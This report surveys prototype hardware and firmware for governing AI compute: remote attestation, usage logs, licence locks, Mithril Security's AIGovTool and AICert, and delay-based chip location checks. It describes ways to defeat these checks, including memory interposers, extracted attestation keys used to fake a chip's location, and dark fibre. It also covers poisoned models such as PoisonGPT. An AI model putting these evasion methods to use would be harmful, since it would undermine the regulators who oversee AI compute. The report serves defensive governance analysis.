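# Startups and engineering nonprofits building prototype AI governance hardware and firmware

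## What are these teams building, and what does it have to prove?

AI governance hardware is computing equipment that, together with its firmware (the low-level software that controls it), lets an outsider check how someone uses AI chips. The outsider might check where a chip is, which model it runs, how much computation it has done or whether its owner followed a rule. Researchers have proposed using such hardware to enforce export controls, apply national AI laws and verify compliance with international treaties. A few small startups, engineering firms and nonprofits have built working prototypes.

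The interest comes partly from a gap in existing rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on computing figures that developers report, and none has an independent technical way to check them. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

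Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, would like a data centre operator to be able to prove, for example, that its chips have served customers only the version of an AI model that a regulator approved after safety tests. The operator won't give the regulator the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone with a copy could run the model, and it has promised customers not to share their conversations. Visiting the data centre helps little, since a rack of chips looks the same whichever model it is running.

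In computer security terms, the *prover* operates the AI hardware and makes a claim about it, and the *verifier* checks the claim without trusting the prover. Either can be a company or a government.

The operator's claim contains several smaller ones. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a framework that divides the problem into four parts, which in this case come to the following:

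- The chips that the operator lists as serving the approved model really did serve it.
- That model has the required property, meaning here that it is the one that passed the tests.
- The same chips did no other large jobs on the side.
- The operator has no further large cluster of chips that it left off the list.

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater attacks the easiest part, so the arrangement is about as strong as its weakest part. Remote attestation, the technique many prototypes start from, applies mainly to the first two parts.

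### How remote attestation works

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. Running workloads inside TEEs is called *confidential computing*. Chip makers developed it for cloud customers. In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines, can read and change everything in them. AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never holds, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026).

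Suppose the data centre uses NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU to support confidential computing. The operator starts its serving software in a protected virtual machine on the CPU, and the TEE then extends to the GPU over an encrypted connection. This keeps the weights and the conversations private. To find out what is running, the regulator also needs *remote attestation*, a signed statement from the hardware about its current firmware and software, which the regulator can check from a distance.

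The process begins at the factory, where NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each H100's fuses and keeps the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check signatures made with the private key but cannot forge them. The private key and the circuit around it form the *root of trust*, and every later check rests on the assumption that this component is trustworthy.

When the machine starts, it measures its software one layer at a time. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short number computed from a file. Any change to the file gives a different number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a reference document from the Internet Engineering Task Force, describes an arrangement in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating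 system's kernel. Because no layer measures itself and there is nothing beneath the bottom layer to measure it, the verifier has to take the manufacturer's word for that layer. On an AMD server, a small separate processor on the CPU die also measures the virtual machine's initial contents, including whatever serving software the operator put in them.

Next comes the signature. The regulator sends a fresh random number *n*. The hardware combines it with the measurement *m* and returns

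*s* = Sign(private key, *m* ‖ *n*),

where ‖ means joining the two together. Because *n* is new each time, the operator can't answer with an old report from a day when the right software was running.

The regulator now checks that *s* matches a public key the maker has certified, that the maker has not since revoked that certificate, and that *m* matches the value approved software should give. NVIDIA runs online services for all three checks, including a library of reference values (Intel's term is "golden measurements") for its own firmware. The CPU's report is checked separately, in Intel's case through a service that Intel runs.

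No chip maker can supply the reference value for the operator's serving software, though. Someone the regulator trusts has to read the software's source code, build it and compute the hash. A launch measurement covers only what was in the virtual machine at the start, and weights usually arrive later as a very large file. The serving software must therefore hash the weights itself, and either refuse any file but the approved one or include the weights' hash in what the hardware signs. The regulator compares that hash with one the safety testers recorded. If the two match, the regulator has good evidence of which model the machine loaded, without seeing the weights or any conversations.

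The encryption slows computation only modestly. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead of the encrypted link between CPU and GPU at under 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's newer Blackwell systems also encrypt the links between GPUs, so the method can now protect large models that need several GPUs at once.

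The regulator still has to trust the chip maker, and has limited ways to check whether that trust is justified. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how the H100's protections work from scattered information, because NVIDIA had published no full specification.

### Attestation, usage logging and policy enforcement

A prototype may attest to software, log how much work a chip has done, or enforce a rule. Products often combine these functions, but each function proves something different and fails in a different way.

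Attestation establishes that a genuine chip started with particular software, but not that the software is any good. Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior", and a machine will correctly report the hash of a program with a backdoor in it. Attestation also covers only the machines that someone asks about, at the time they ask. An operator could attest forty servers on Monday morning, restart them at noon with another model, and never disclose that a forty-first server exists.

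Usage logging covers the time in between. The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data traffic and power, and Ansari discusses adapting them for governance. He rates this the cheapest route and the weakest against a cheater, since the counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them. A regulator also can't simply combine the counters with the privacy of confidential computing, at least on the design NVIDIA described around the H100's launch. That design switches off all performance counters in full confidential mode, because an attacker could use them to infer what the protected program is doing.

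A richer log would consist of signed certificates, one for each job, identifying the code, model and data that went into it. Baker and colleagues point out that such certificates can all be authentic and still leave out jobs, because a prover might delete an awkward certificate or never create it. They suggest closing the gap with *secure boot*, a feature that lets a chip run only approved system software, so that this software always writes the log. The verifier could then compare the certificates with the chips' total capacity. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a thirty-day month, so if the certificates add up to 650,000, the operator would have to account for the other 70,000. But a count of operations alone wouldn't identify the model, and no log covers chips that the verifier doesn't know about.

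Policy enforcement can in principle reach those chips, because the device refuses to work, or slows down, unless its owner complies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes such mechanisms from those that only give outsiders a better view. It also discusses "offline licensing", in which a chip operates only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. In one version that Ansari cites, a GPU drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A hidden data centre full of such chips would soon become useless to its owner.

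This requires much more from the hardware. If the owner can remove the lock, it gives no protection, and nobody would find out it was gone without some other source of evidence. A lock also enforces its rule as written, and a limit on operations may be a poor proxy for the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Control over licences is also a political problem, because a government that can switch off another country's chips has a weapon. Ansari considers this objection more serious than the engineering ones. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, which would help but would still require agreement on who those parties are.

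### Three attackers

How much any of this evidence is worth depends on who might want to fake it.

A *remote hacker* gets into the operator's systems over the network but never touches a machine. TEEs exist for roughly this situation. Asad and colleagues describe an attacker who fully controls the hypervisor and can pause the virtual machine, copy and rearrange its encrypted memory, and interrupt the program at will. SEV-SNP makes most of these powers useless, but programs still leak some information through timing and shared caches. On the first generation of SEV-SNP chips, researchers also chained together firmware bugs to extract the secret that report signatures depend on, which let them forge reports for those chips.

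The *dishonest cloud operator* can open the server. Ansari expects cheating companies to rely mostly on software, by altering firmware or disguising one kind of job as another, but an operator can also attack the hardware. In 2025 researchers disclosed two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extracted secrets from TEEs using an interposer, a device that sits between a server's memory modules and their slots.

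Vendors of commercial confidential computing don't promise to stop this. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor, but relies on the same company, as owner of the building, to leave the hardware alone. This seems sensible for a bank that rents servers, because a cloud company has little reason to attack its own customers and a lot of business to lose. It fits AI governance badly, because the regulator in the example suspects the company that has physical access to the machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defences, observes that machines in closely guarded data centres resist physical attack better, since an attacker has to get in and install something. That gives the regulator little protection here, because the guards work for the prover.

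NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the threats that the H100's protections address. On the same page, it explains that the GPU's own memory is not encrypted because it considers that memory secure against "everyday physical attack tools". An operator with money and a strong motive may well own better tools. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* concludes, probably rightly, that a verifier has to assess where a TEE runs separately from the attestation it produces.

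The hardest opponent is a *state that owns the building*. It can direct the staff, decide when inspectors may enter and pay for a semiconductor laboratory. Ansari thinks such an attacker could rewire a chip's circuits with a focused ion beam, but doubts that anyone could do this to thousands of chips. He worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which would reach every chip in a production run. Baker and colleagues note that in an agreement between the US and China, the verifier may not trust the companies that designed and made the chips. In that case, the root of trust is also in dispute.

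Opinions differ on how well the hardware must withstand attack by a state. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against skilled physical attack, potentially up to state level. Ansari thinks it is enough for tampering to leave traces that an inspector can find later, as in the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. This lower standard is easier to build to, but it depends on inspectors reaching a fair sample of the chips, and the state controls their access.

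### Who builds the prototypes

Security startups mostly work with protections that commercial chips already have. Mithril Security built its tools with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, and Lucid Computing runs a testbed where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification mechanisms. Hardware engineering firms make separate devices. Amodo, for example, is assembling a pilot that would record traffic between chips and recompute part of the work. Nonprofits such as the Future of Life Institute and OpenMined, which develops privacy software, support or build tools that have no obvious commercial buyer yet. Much of the startups' work depends on keys, firmware and trusted execution environments supplied by chip makers, chiefly NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, which designed them for cloud customers.

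## What did Mithril Security build with the Future of Life Institute?

Mithril Security, a Paris startup that launched in 2021, built two demonstrations with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). AIGovTool, released in November 2023, lets the owner of an AI model lease it to someone else, cap how often they use it and end their access. AICert, announced in July 2024, produces a signed record of the code and data that went into a model. Both rely on security features that many servers already have, so the partners could build them in software without designing a chip.

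### BlindAI, the software underneath

AIGovTool is built on BlindAI, Mithril's open-source program for running AI models on sensitive data such as medical images. BlindAI runs inside an *enclave*, a TEE that Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create for a single program. Unlike SEV-SNP, SGX leaves the operating system outside the protected area, so there is less code to trust. However, the program in the enclave has to stay secure even if an attacker controls the operating system.

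In early 2023 Mithril hired Quarkslab, a French security firm, to audit BlindAI for weaknesses. The audit lasted 40 days, according to Mithril Security's *BlindAI Core Security Assessment* (2023). Quarkslab's auditors, Goudarzi, Aumaitre and Tofighi Shirazi (2023), reported one low-severity vulnerability and seven minor weaknesses, and concluded that none was critical or exploitable. The vulnerability let a user exhaust the server's memory by uploading many models, so Mithril restricted uploads to administrators. The auditors also questioned the use of a little-used web-server library. Mithril kept it, saying that standard libraries are much larger and rely on the operating system being trustworthy, though it acknowledged that its choice was less tested in practice.

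This was a good result for a narrow test. Quarkslab examined only the server, in version 0.0.2 of a preview. It did not examine the client, the program on the user's side that checks the enclave's attestation, and Goudarzi and colleagues warned that attackers could easily get in that way. The audit also ended in March 2023, and Mithril Security's *aigovtool* (2023), the code repository for AIGovTool, dates only from that July, so Quarkslab can't have tested the usage cap or the off-switch. Millet's *Mithril Security Summer Update*, a mid-2024 review of the company's work, slightly overstates the result when it says that the audit found no vulnerabilities.

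### AIGovTool: a leased model with a quota

AIGovTool is meant for a *custodian* that owns a powerful model and a *borrower* that wants to run it on its own premises. On an ordinary server the borrower could simply copy the weights. The borrower is therefore the prover, and the custodian is the verifier. In the arrangement that Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes, the custodian ships the borrower a server with a third-generation Intel Xeon processor and sets a quota of queries. The rest goes as follows:

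1. The enclave starts on the borrower's premises. It contains the serving software but no model.
2. The enclave contacts the custodian's server and sends an attestation report.
3. The custodian checks that the report comes from a genuine enclave running the expected code. The two machines agree on an encryption key.
4. The custodian sends the model, which only the enclave can decrypt.
5. A user sends the enclave a query. The enclave checks with the custodian's server that the user has some quota left.
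6. If so, the enclave runs the model and returns the answer. If not, it refuses, and can ask the custodian for a larger quota.

In the third step, AIGovTool protects the weights with *attested TLS*, a version of the protocol that secures web traffic. It ties the key for the encrypted connection to the attestation report, so the custodian knows that the connection ends inside the enclave it has just checked. Otherwise, the borrower could forward a real enclave's report but put its own computer at the other end of the connection, and the custodian would send the weights straight to the borrower.

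BlindAI also keeps nothing after an enclave shuts down. If AIGovTool does the same, a borrower who shuts down the enclave has no weights file to recover and must go through attestation again to get the model back.

The quota is measured in queries. Mithril demonstrated it with COVIDNet, a small network that looks for signs of COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Each X-ray takes about the same amount of computation, so the number of queries is a reasonable measure of use. It would be a poor measure for a language model, since one user may ask for a single word and another for a long report. A custodian would have to count tokens (the pieces of words that the model reads and writes) or arithmetic operations instead.

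To withdraw permission, the custodian only has to shut down its own server, because the enclave needs approval from that server before each query. The borrower can't get around this by blocking the connection, since the enclave doesn't run a query if it receives no reply. Deleting the check from the software wouldn't work either, because that would change the hash of the code and the custodian would not send the weights.

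But this also means a network fault at the custodian's end stops the borrower's service, just as a deliberate order does. The Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) suggests that a country like the US could lease advanced models to its allies in this way. The ally would face the same political problem as with chip licences, plus the risk of an accidental shutdown.

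Each party learns fairly little about the others. The custodian sees how many queries users have made and any requests for more, but the published workflow does not send it the queries or the answers. The borrower hosts the machine without seeing the weights, and users see their own results. The borrower must still check that the enclave's software doesn't secretly send the queries back to the custodian. It can check by reading the code, which Mithril released under the Apache 2.0 open-source licence, and comparing its hash with the one in the attestation report.

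### Why AIGovTool could run only small models

The Xeon, a CPU, did all the computing. Running a neural network consists mostly of multiplications, and a GPU can do far more of them at once. The enclave couldn't use an ordinary GPU because SGX protects only the CPU and its memory, so the borrower could have copied any weights sent to the GPU.

The best guide to AIGovTool's speed is a set of timings for BlindAI. Huynh, in *Introducing BlindAI, an Open-Source, Privacy-Friendly AI Deployment in Rust*, reports results on a Xeon Platinum 8370C:

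| Model | Task | Time per inference |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | Judging the sentiment of a text | 28 milliseconds |
| Facenet | Recognising faces | 47 milliseconds |
| Wav2vec2 | Turning speech into text | 617 milliseconds |

These times are short enough for many uses, but DistilBERT has only about 66 million parameters. A language model with 70 billion parameters is roughly a thousand times larger and repeats its calculation for every token it generates. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone take 140 gigabytes. Huynh says that enclaves are almost as fast as unprotected servers, but gives no unprotected timings for the same models, so readers can't tell how much SGX slowed them down.

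Millet calls it "quite unrealistic" to use an SGX-only system with large language models. When the Future of Life Institute released AIGovTool, it said the tool was not necessarily ready to deploy because of its performance and because some hardware attacks still needed mitigation. Those attacks matter because the plan puts the server in the borrower's building, where the borrower could open the case. Mithril's instructions for trying the tool use SGX machines in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Anyone who follows them can confirm that the quota and off-switch work, but Microsoft guards those machines, so the trial doesn't test whether the controls would withstand a borrower with physical access.

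### AICert and the Secure AI Bill of Materials

A custodian can use AIGovTool without knowing how its model was made. Mithril's 2023 demonstration, PoisonGPT, had already shown why that might be a problem. Mithril altered GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to spread misinformation, then uploaded the altered copy to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Millet recalls in *AICert v1.0* that standard benchmarks did not detect the change.

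*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) argues that publishing code and training data isn't enough to let outsiders verify how a model was trained. Training a model twice on the same data with the same code can produce different weights, so an outsider who repeats the training and gets a different result has learned little. Repeating the training of a large model would also be very expensive. The paper concludes that a trusted system has to record the training as it happens. This would produce a *Secure AI Bill of Materials*, a signed list of what went into the model, tied to one set of weights. Mithril designed AICert to support GPUs because a related project, Model Transparency, did not.

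AICert relies on a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a component that stores measurements and signs them. Most servers have one as a chip on the motherboard. A TPM keeps its measurements in registers, and software can't simply write a value of its choice into them. It can only *extend* a register:

*r*<sub>new</sub> = H(*r*<sub>old</sub> ‖ *h*),

where H is a hash function and *h* is the new measurement. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. A malicious program that starts late can add to the record but can't erase what came before.

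Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* explains how the system uses these registers. AICert first starts a virtual machine with an operating system image that Mithril designed for it, and the TPM measures the firmware and operating system as they load. The machine then downloads a base model, a dataset and a configuration file, and AICert records their hashes in register 14. Next it fine-tunes the model (trains an existing model further) with an open-source tool called Axolotl. It hashes the finished weights into register 8 and asks for a signature over all the registers. In simplified form, the certificate is

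*c* = Sign(TPM key, *r*<sub>software</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>inputs</sub> ‖ *r*<sub>outputs</sub>).

AICert relies on the software measurement to show that a model was trained on a particular dataset. A signature over their two hashes isn't enough, since anyone can hash a dataset and an unrelated model. Someone who reads AICert's code can see that it records the output hash only after training on the inputs it hashed. If the software registers match that code, and the software worked as intended, the two hashes must come from the same run.

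The machine also has to keep other data out. The instructions in the project's code repository, Mithril Security's *AICert* (2023), require the user to pin the base model and dataset to exact versions, and Axolotl then trains with no outside connection. The network rules are part of the operating system image, so changing them would change a register too.

To check a certificate, a buyer or regulator runs AICert's client software, which compares the software registers with known values. The client has no known values for the input and output hashes, so users have to compare those themselves, according to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*.

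### What an AICert certificate proves

Suppose a developer slips 50 poisoned examples into a dataset of 2,000. AICert hashes the dataset, trains on it and issues a valid certificate. An auditor who has the dataset can confirm that the developer trained on it and search it for the poisoned examples. If the developer keeps the dataset secret, the auditor has little besides the hash to examine.

Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier can confirm that fine-tuning used no copyrighted data and introduced no backdoors, but later in the same article they acknowledge that the project does not yet detect poisoned models or datasets. According to its technical documentation, AICert certifies only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, which is the claim the mechanism can support. A separate prototype, *Attestable Audits* (2025), runs safety benchmarks inside Amazon's Nitro Enclaves to provide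 evidence of how a model performs. Its results can be no more informative than the benchmarks.

AICert also covers only fine-tuning. It records the base model as a hashed input, and any backdoor already in that model passes into the new one. The same gap affects limits on computation. The certificate states how much computation was used, as counted by the training software rather than the hardware. Because AICert measures the software, a developer can't secretly edit it to report less. But the figure leaves out the computation used to train the base model. In Mithril's sample configuration, a model with 1.1 billion parameters is fine-tuned on about 2,000 examples. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, one pass through them takes about 10<sup>16</sup> operations, or a billionth of the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>.

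The root of trust is another weak point. On Azure, AICert uses a virtual TPM, which Microsoft provides to the virtual machine, rather than a chip the verifier could inspect. Mithril acknowledges in its documentation that users have to trust the cloud provider. As with cloud TEEs, this works much less well when the prover owns the data centre, because the prover would then control the TPM.

Mithril adopted virtual TPMs while building BlindLlama, a GPU-based successor to BlindAI that OpenAI partly supported. Millet explains that no NVIDIA GPU with confidential computing was available when the work began. AICert's default machine uses an A100, a GPU from the generation before the H100. AICert doesn't keep the training data private, but Mithril planned to add that protection within a year.

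The repository lists "no slowdown" during training among AICert's features but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible, because AICert does its hashing before and after training and doesn't encrypt the GPU's work. The repository warns against using AICert in production, and Aguirre and Millet said no third party had audited it and its robustness was untested.

### The sale of Mithril and the end of development

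Mithril had begun to move away from this work before it announced AICert. According to Sifted, a news site that covers European startups, Mithril's founder Daniel Huynh wrote in early 2024 that the company would put its resources into LaVague, a set of tools for building AI agents that operate websites. A banner on the Mithril Security website advertised LaVague above a list of products that still included AIGovTool and AICert. Even so, in mid-2024 Millet promised GPU support for AIGovTool by the end of the year and planned features that would let several parties own a model jointly or slow it down without switching it off.

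None of this had appeared in the public AIGovTool code by April 2025. Mithril Security last changed that code on 30 November 2023, the day FLI announced the tool. AICert was last changed on 25 June 2024, four weeks before it was announced, and Mithril Security had added nothing more by May 2025. Mithril Security's *blindai* (2022) was last updated in March 2024, although the company's article about AIGovTool had already described BlindAI as no longer maintained.

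In 2025 Sifted reported that H Company, a Paris startup that builds AI agents, had quietly bought Mithril. Two people with direct knowledge of the deal said it closed in the second half of 2024. Huynh and part of his team joined H, though one source said he had since left. Neither H nor Huynh replied to Sifted, so the report rests on unnamed sources. The French Tech Journal's *La Machine #29* (2025) repeated the news but credited Sifted.

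H seems to have bought the company for its web agents. After the purchase, H concentrated more on automated website testing, according to one of Sifted's sources, and it was preparing a product for that market. AIGovTool's code had stopped changing months before the acquisition, and the company had already chosen another business, so the acquisition was probably not the main reason work on the governance tools ended. It did make a return to that work less likely, because some of the people who understood the code now worked on something else.

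A new owner can't take back code that Mithril has already released under the Apache licence, and anyone may copy, change or sell it, but keeping it secure is harder. For example, AICert's client compares firmware measurements with fixed reference values, and those measurements change when a cloud company updates its firmware. A machine that nobody had tampered with would then fail the check until someone worked out new values and users had a reason to trust them. BlindAI depended on a data-encoding library that its original author had abandoned, so Mithril maintained its own copy. A regulator that had adopted either tool would now have to find another team to do this maintenance, and probably pay for a new audit.

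Researchers have continued to work on the underlying idea. RAND, an American research organisation, cites AICert in *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents an open-source platform that trains models and automatically issues signed bills of materials for them. The platform records the training independently, so a verifier doesn't have to rely on the developer's training code for an accurate report. The verifier still has to trust whoever runs the platform, much as AICert's users had to trust Microsoft.

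## Can a product prove which country an AI chip is in?

An AICert certificate identifies the software and data a machine used but not the machine's location, which matters most to a regulator enforcing export controls. The US restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by buying through other countries. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes how shell companies and distributors in places such as Malaysia import GPUs legally, relabel them and ship them to China, sometimes 10,000 at a time.

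The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces these controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export, as Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

Timing a chip's replies to messages can show that the chip is within a certain distance of a known place. This is often enough to rule out a particular country, but only if the chip's secret key is still inside the chip.

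### How a reply time limits distance

GPS may seem the obvious tool, but it suits this job badly. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* compares three methods:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning, such as GPS | 3–100 metres | Anyone can fake the signal for about $200, and it may not reach inside a data centre |
| Nearby mobile masts and Wi-Fi routers | 50–500 metres in cities | Relies on insecure public networks and usually needs an extra antenna |
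| Reply time | 10–1,000 kilometres | Imprecise, and needs trusted servers in many places |

In the first two methods, the chip reports signals from outside, so a dishonest owner can supply false ones. IAPS prefers the third, *delay-based location verification*, because it is harder to fool and probably needs no new hardware.

The method is a timed version of remote attestation. A server at a known place, known as a *landmark*, sends the chip a fresh random number to sign, checks the signature that comes back and records how long the reply took. No signal can travel faster than light, so a quick reply can't have come from far away:

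*d* ≤ *v* × (*t* − *p*) / 2

Here *d* is the distance from the landmark to the chip, *v* is the speed of the signal, *t* is the round-trip time and *p* is the time the chip spends processing the message. The formula divides by two because the signal travels the distance twice.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, including 2 for processing on the chip, the chip is at most 200 × (10 − 2) / 2 = 800 km away. Cables rarely run straight and routers add delays, so the chip is probably much closer and the limit, though correct, is loose.

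A dishonest owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so the chip can look farther from the landmark than it is, but not nearer. This is useful for export controls because a smuggler wants a chip in China to appear close to a landmark in Malaysia.

The verifier also has to choose *p* and *v* carefully. If it allows 2 milliseconds for processing but the chip can finish in 0.5 milliseconds, the true limit in the example is 950 km, not 800 km.

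Choosing the speed is harder. A verifier might assume a typical internet speed, such as 100 km per millisecond, which would halve the limit to 400 km. IAPS warns that an adversary could defeat this with *dark fibre*, spare cable that carries no other traffic and so avoids the usual congestion and detours. A chip 700 km away on a direct line could reply in 9 milliseconds, including processing, and the verifier would wrongly place it within 350 km. A radio link through air is even faster, at almost 300 km per millisecond. To allow for this, a verifier would have to extend the 800 km limit to 1,200 km.

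### Several servers, and the trouble with borders

A measurement from one landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle, and a second landmark narrows this to the overlap of two circles. If two landmarks are 1,000 km apart and their measurements put the chip within 700 km of one and 600 km of the other, the overlap is 300 km wide along the line between them but about 830 km long. A third landmark off to one side can shorten the overlap. Distant landmarks usually help less, because longer routes add more unexplained delay.

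If the circles don't overlap, no single chip could have sent all the replies. Either a measurement is wrong or two machines have the same key.

The precision a verifier needs depends on how far the chip's claimed location is from the country to be ruled out. An 800 km circle around Singapore covers peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, but ends more than 1,000 km short of Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A reply slow enough to narrow a chip's location only to that circle can therefore still show that the chip isn't in China. The same circle around Hanoi includes the Chinese cities of Nanning and Kunming, so an equally slow reply there couldn't rule out China.

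Better timing would help in Hanoi, roughly 140 km from the Chinese border, but not in Lào Cai, a Vietnamese city across a river from the Chinese town of Hekou. To distinguish between two places a kilometre apart, the verifier would have to account for every hundredth of a millisecond in the reply.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) for a best accuracy of about 20 miles, though it took the figure from another news site. Twenty miles corresponds to about a third of a millisecond. Even at that accuracy, the method couldn't tell Lào Cai in Vietnam from Hekou in China, or reliably distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

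Somebody would have to visit the doubtful sites. According to a summary on CSET's *export controls* page, timing is more cost-effective than physical inspection, and the best arrangement for the whole system would probably be timing supplemented by a small number of inspections.

Cost estimates vary. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer reports another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A demonstration with NVIDIA's H100 chips used Google's cloud servers instead, so a verifier might not need to build its own network. Even the highest estimate is small compared with the $1 billion of NVIDIA chips that reached China in three months, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Transformer.

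### The chip and its key

A landmark measures how far away the holder of the private key might be. The method therefore proves where the key is, which is also where the chip is only if nobody can remove the key from the chip or copy it.

A smuggler without the key gains little from forwarding messages. If the chip is in Shenzhen and a computer in Kuala Lumpur forwards the landmark's challenge to it, the message has to travel about 2,500 km each way, which adds at least 25 milliseconds in fibre. But if the smuggler extracts the key and puts it in the Kuala Lumpur computer, that computer can answer at once while the chip works in China. The landmark then receives a valid signature within a plausible time, and better clocks would not help detect the deception.

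Owners with physical access have extracted attestation keys from other confidential-computing hardware, and the next section explains how. Whether this defeats location checks depends largely on how easily the attack can be repeated across many chips. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts that software and firmware checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large smuggling operations, which would have to fake the locations of many thousands of chips.

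That argument is reasonable as long as extracting the key from each chip takes substantial work. If a skilled engineer needed a day per key, a shipment of 10,000 GPUs would take 10,000 working days. The argument would be much weaker if a smuggler could automate the extraction, or if a flaw exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips.

IAPS suggests combining location checks with a central registry of chips, their buyers and their expected locations. A regulator could then notice if a chip stopped replying, or if its usual reply time suddenly changed. Neither would prove smuggling, because an operator might have taken a server offline for repair, and a change of internet route can alter reply times.

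Chips in crates also don't reply to timing checks. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing gives little visibility during shipping and warehousing, when smugglers often divert chips. It proposes using delay measurements as a first check, then sending inspectors or asking for a live video tour when something looks wrong.

A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent a GPU in Malaysia and use it over the internet. The chip doesn't move, so a landmark would measure the same delay as before.

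### Recognising a GPU without a stored key

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a hardware fingerprint instead of relying on keys. Chips of the same model leave the factory with small physical differences, so a verifier could record how a particular chip behaves before export and look for the same behaviour later. A smuggler could copy a key into another machine, but would find it harder to copy the physical chip.

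Tee and Happel report up to 100% accuracy in re-identifying GPUs in small-scale tests. Their abstract doesn't give the number of GPUs tested, and 100% was the best result, so accuracy may have been lower under other conditions.

The size of the test matters a great deal, because a method that made no mistakes in 20 independent trials could still have a true error rate of almost 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. Chips also get harder to tell apart as their number grows. If two different GPUs have a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking alike, a particular chip will rarely have a match in a group of 20, but it will have about 100 matches in a fleet of 100,000.

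A practical system would also have to recognise a GPU after its temperature, drivers or age had changed, and reject a machine built to imitate it. It would need to tie the fingerprint to a much faster exchange, too. Light travels 200,000 km through fibre in a second, so a fingerprint that takes a second to collect can't show where the GPU is. If the two weren't tied together, a GPU in China could supply the fingerprint while a computer near the verifier answered the timing test. Fingerprinting is a promising defence against key extraction, but these results are a proof of concept.

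### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, the chip maker NVIDIA announced that it was developing optional software for operators to monitor their GPUs. NVIDIA had shown the software's location feature privately for several months but had not released it, according to a Reuters report relayed in TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GPU location verification feature for AI GPUs to stop smuggling*. NVIDIA presented the software mainly as a way to track power use, faults and performance, and planned to offer location checks first on its Blackwell chips.

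NVIDIA has since released the software for free as Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on each GPU server to collect data about the machine and send it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The program can also run remote attestation on the GPU's firmware, daily or on demand. NVIDIA published the program's source code so customers can inspect what it collects.

Fleet Intelligence's attestation works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips. The product can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but only without attestation. This limit comes from the product rather than the hardware, since the H100 contains an attestation key and has already been used in a location demonstration.

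NVIDIA explains the firmware checks in some detail, but its launch article gives no method or error range for location and reports no attempts to fool the tool. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) states that Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry and communication delays. How much it relies on each matters, because the operator controls the machine that reports telemetry such as an internet address, and a signature over the GPU's firmware doesn't prove that the rest of that data is true.

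NVIDIA told Reuters that the software could identify the country a chip was in but would not say whether it could help against smuggling, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). By 30 November 2026 it had changed its position and announced that it would require *neoclouds* (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) based outside the US to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool now covers more than 100,000 data centre GPUs, by NVIDIA's count, and operators can use it to show BIS auditors which chips they have and where.

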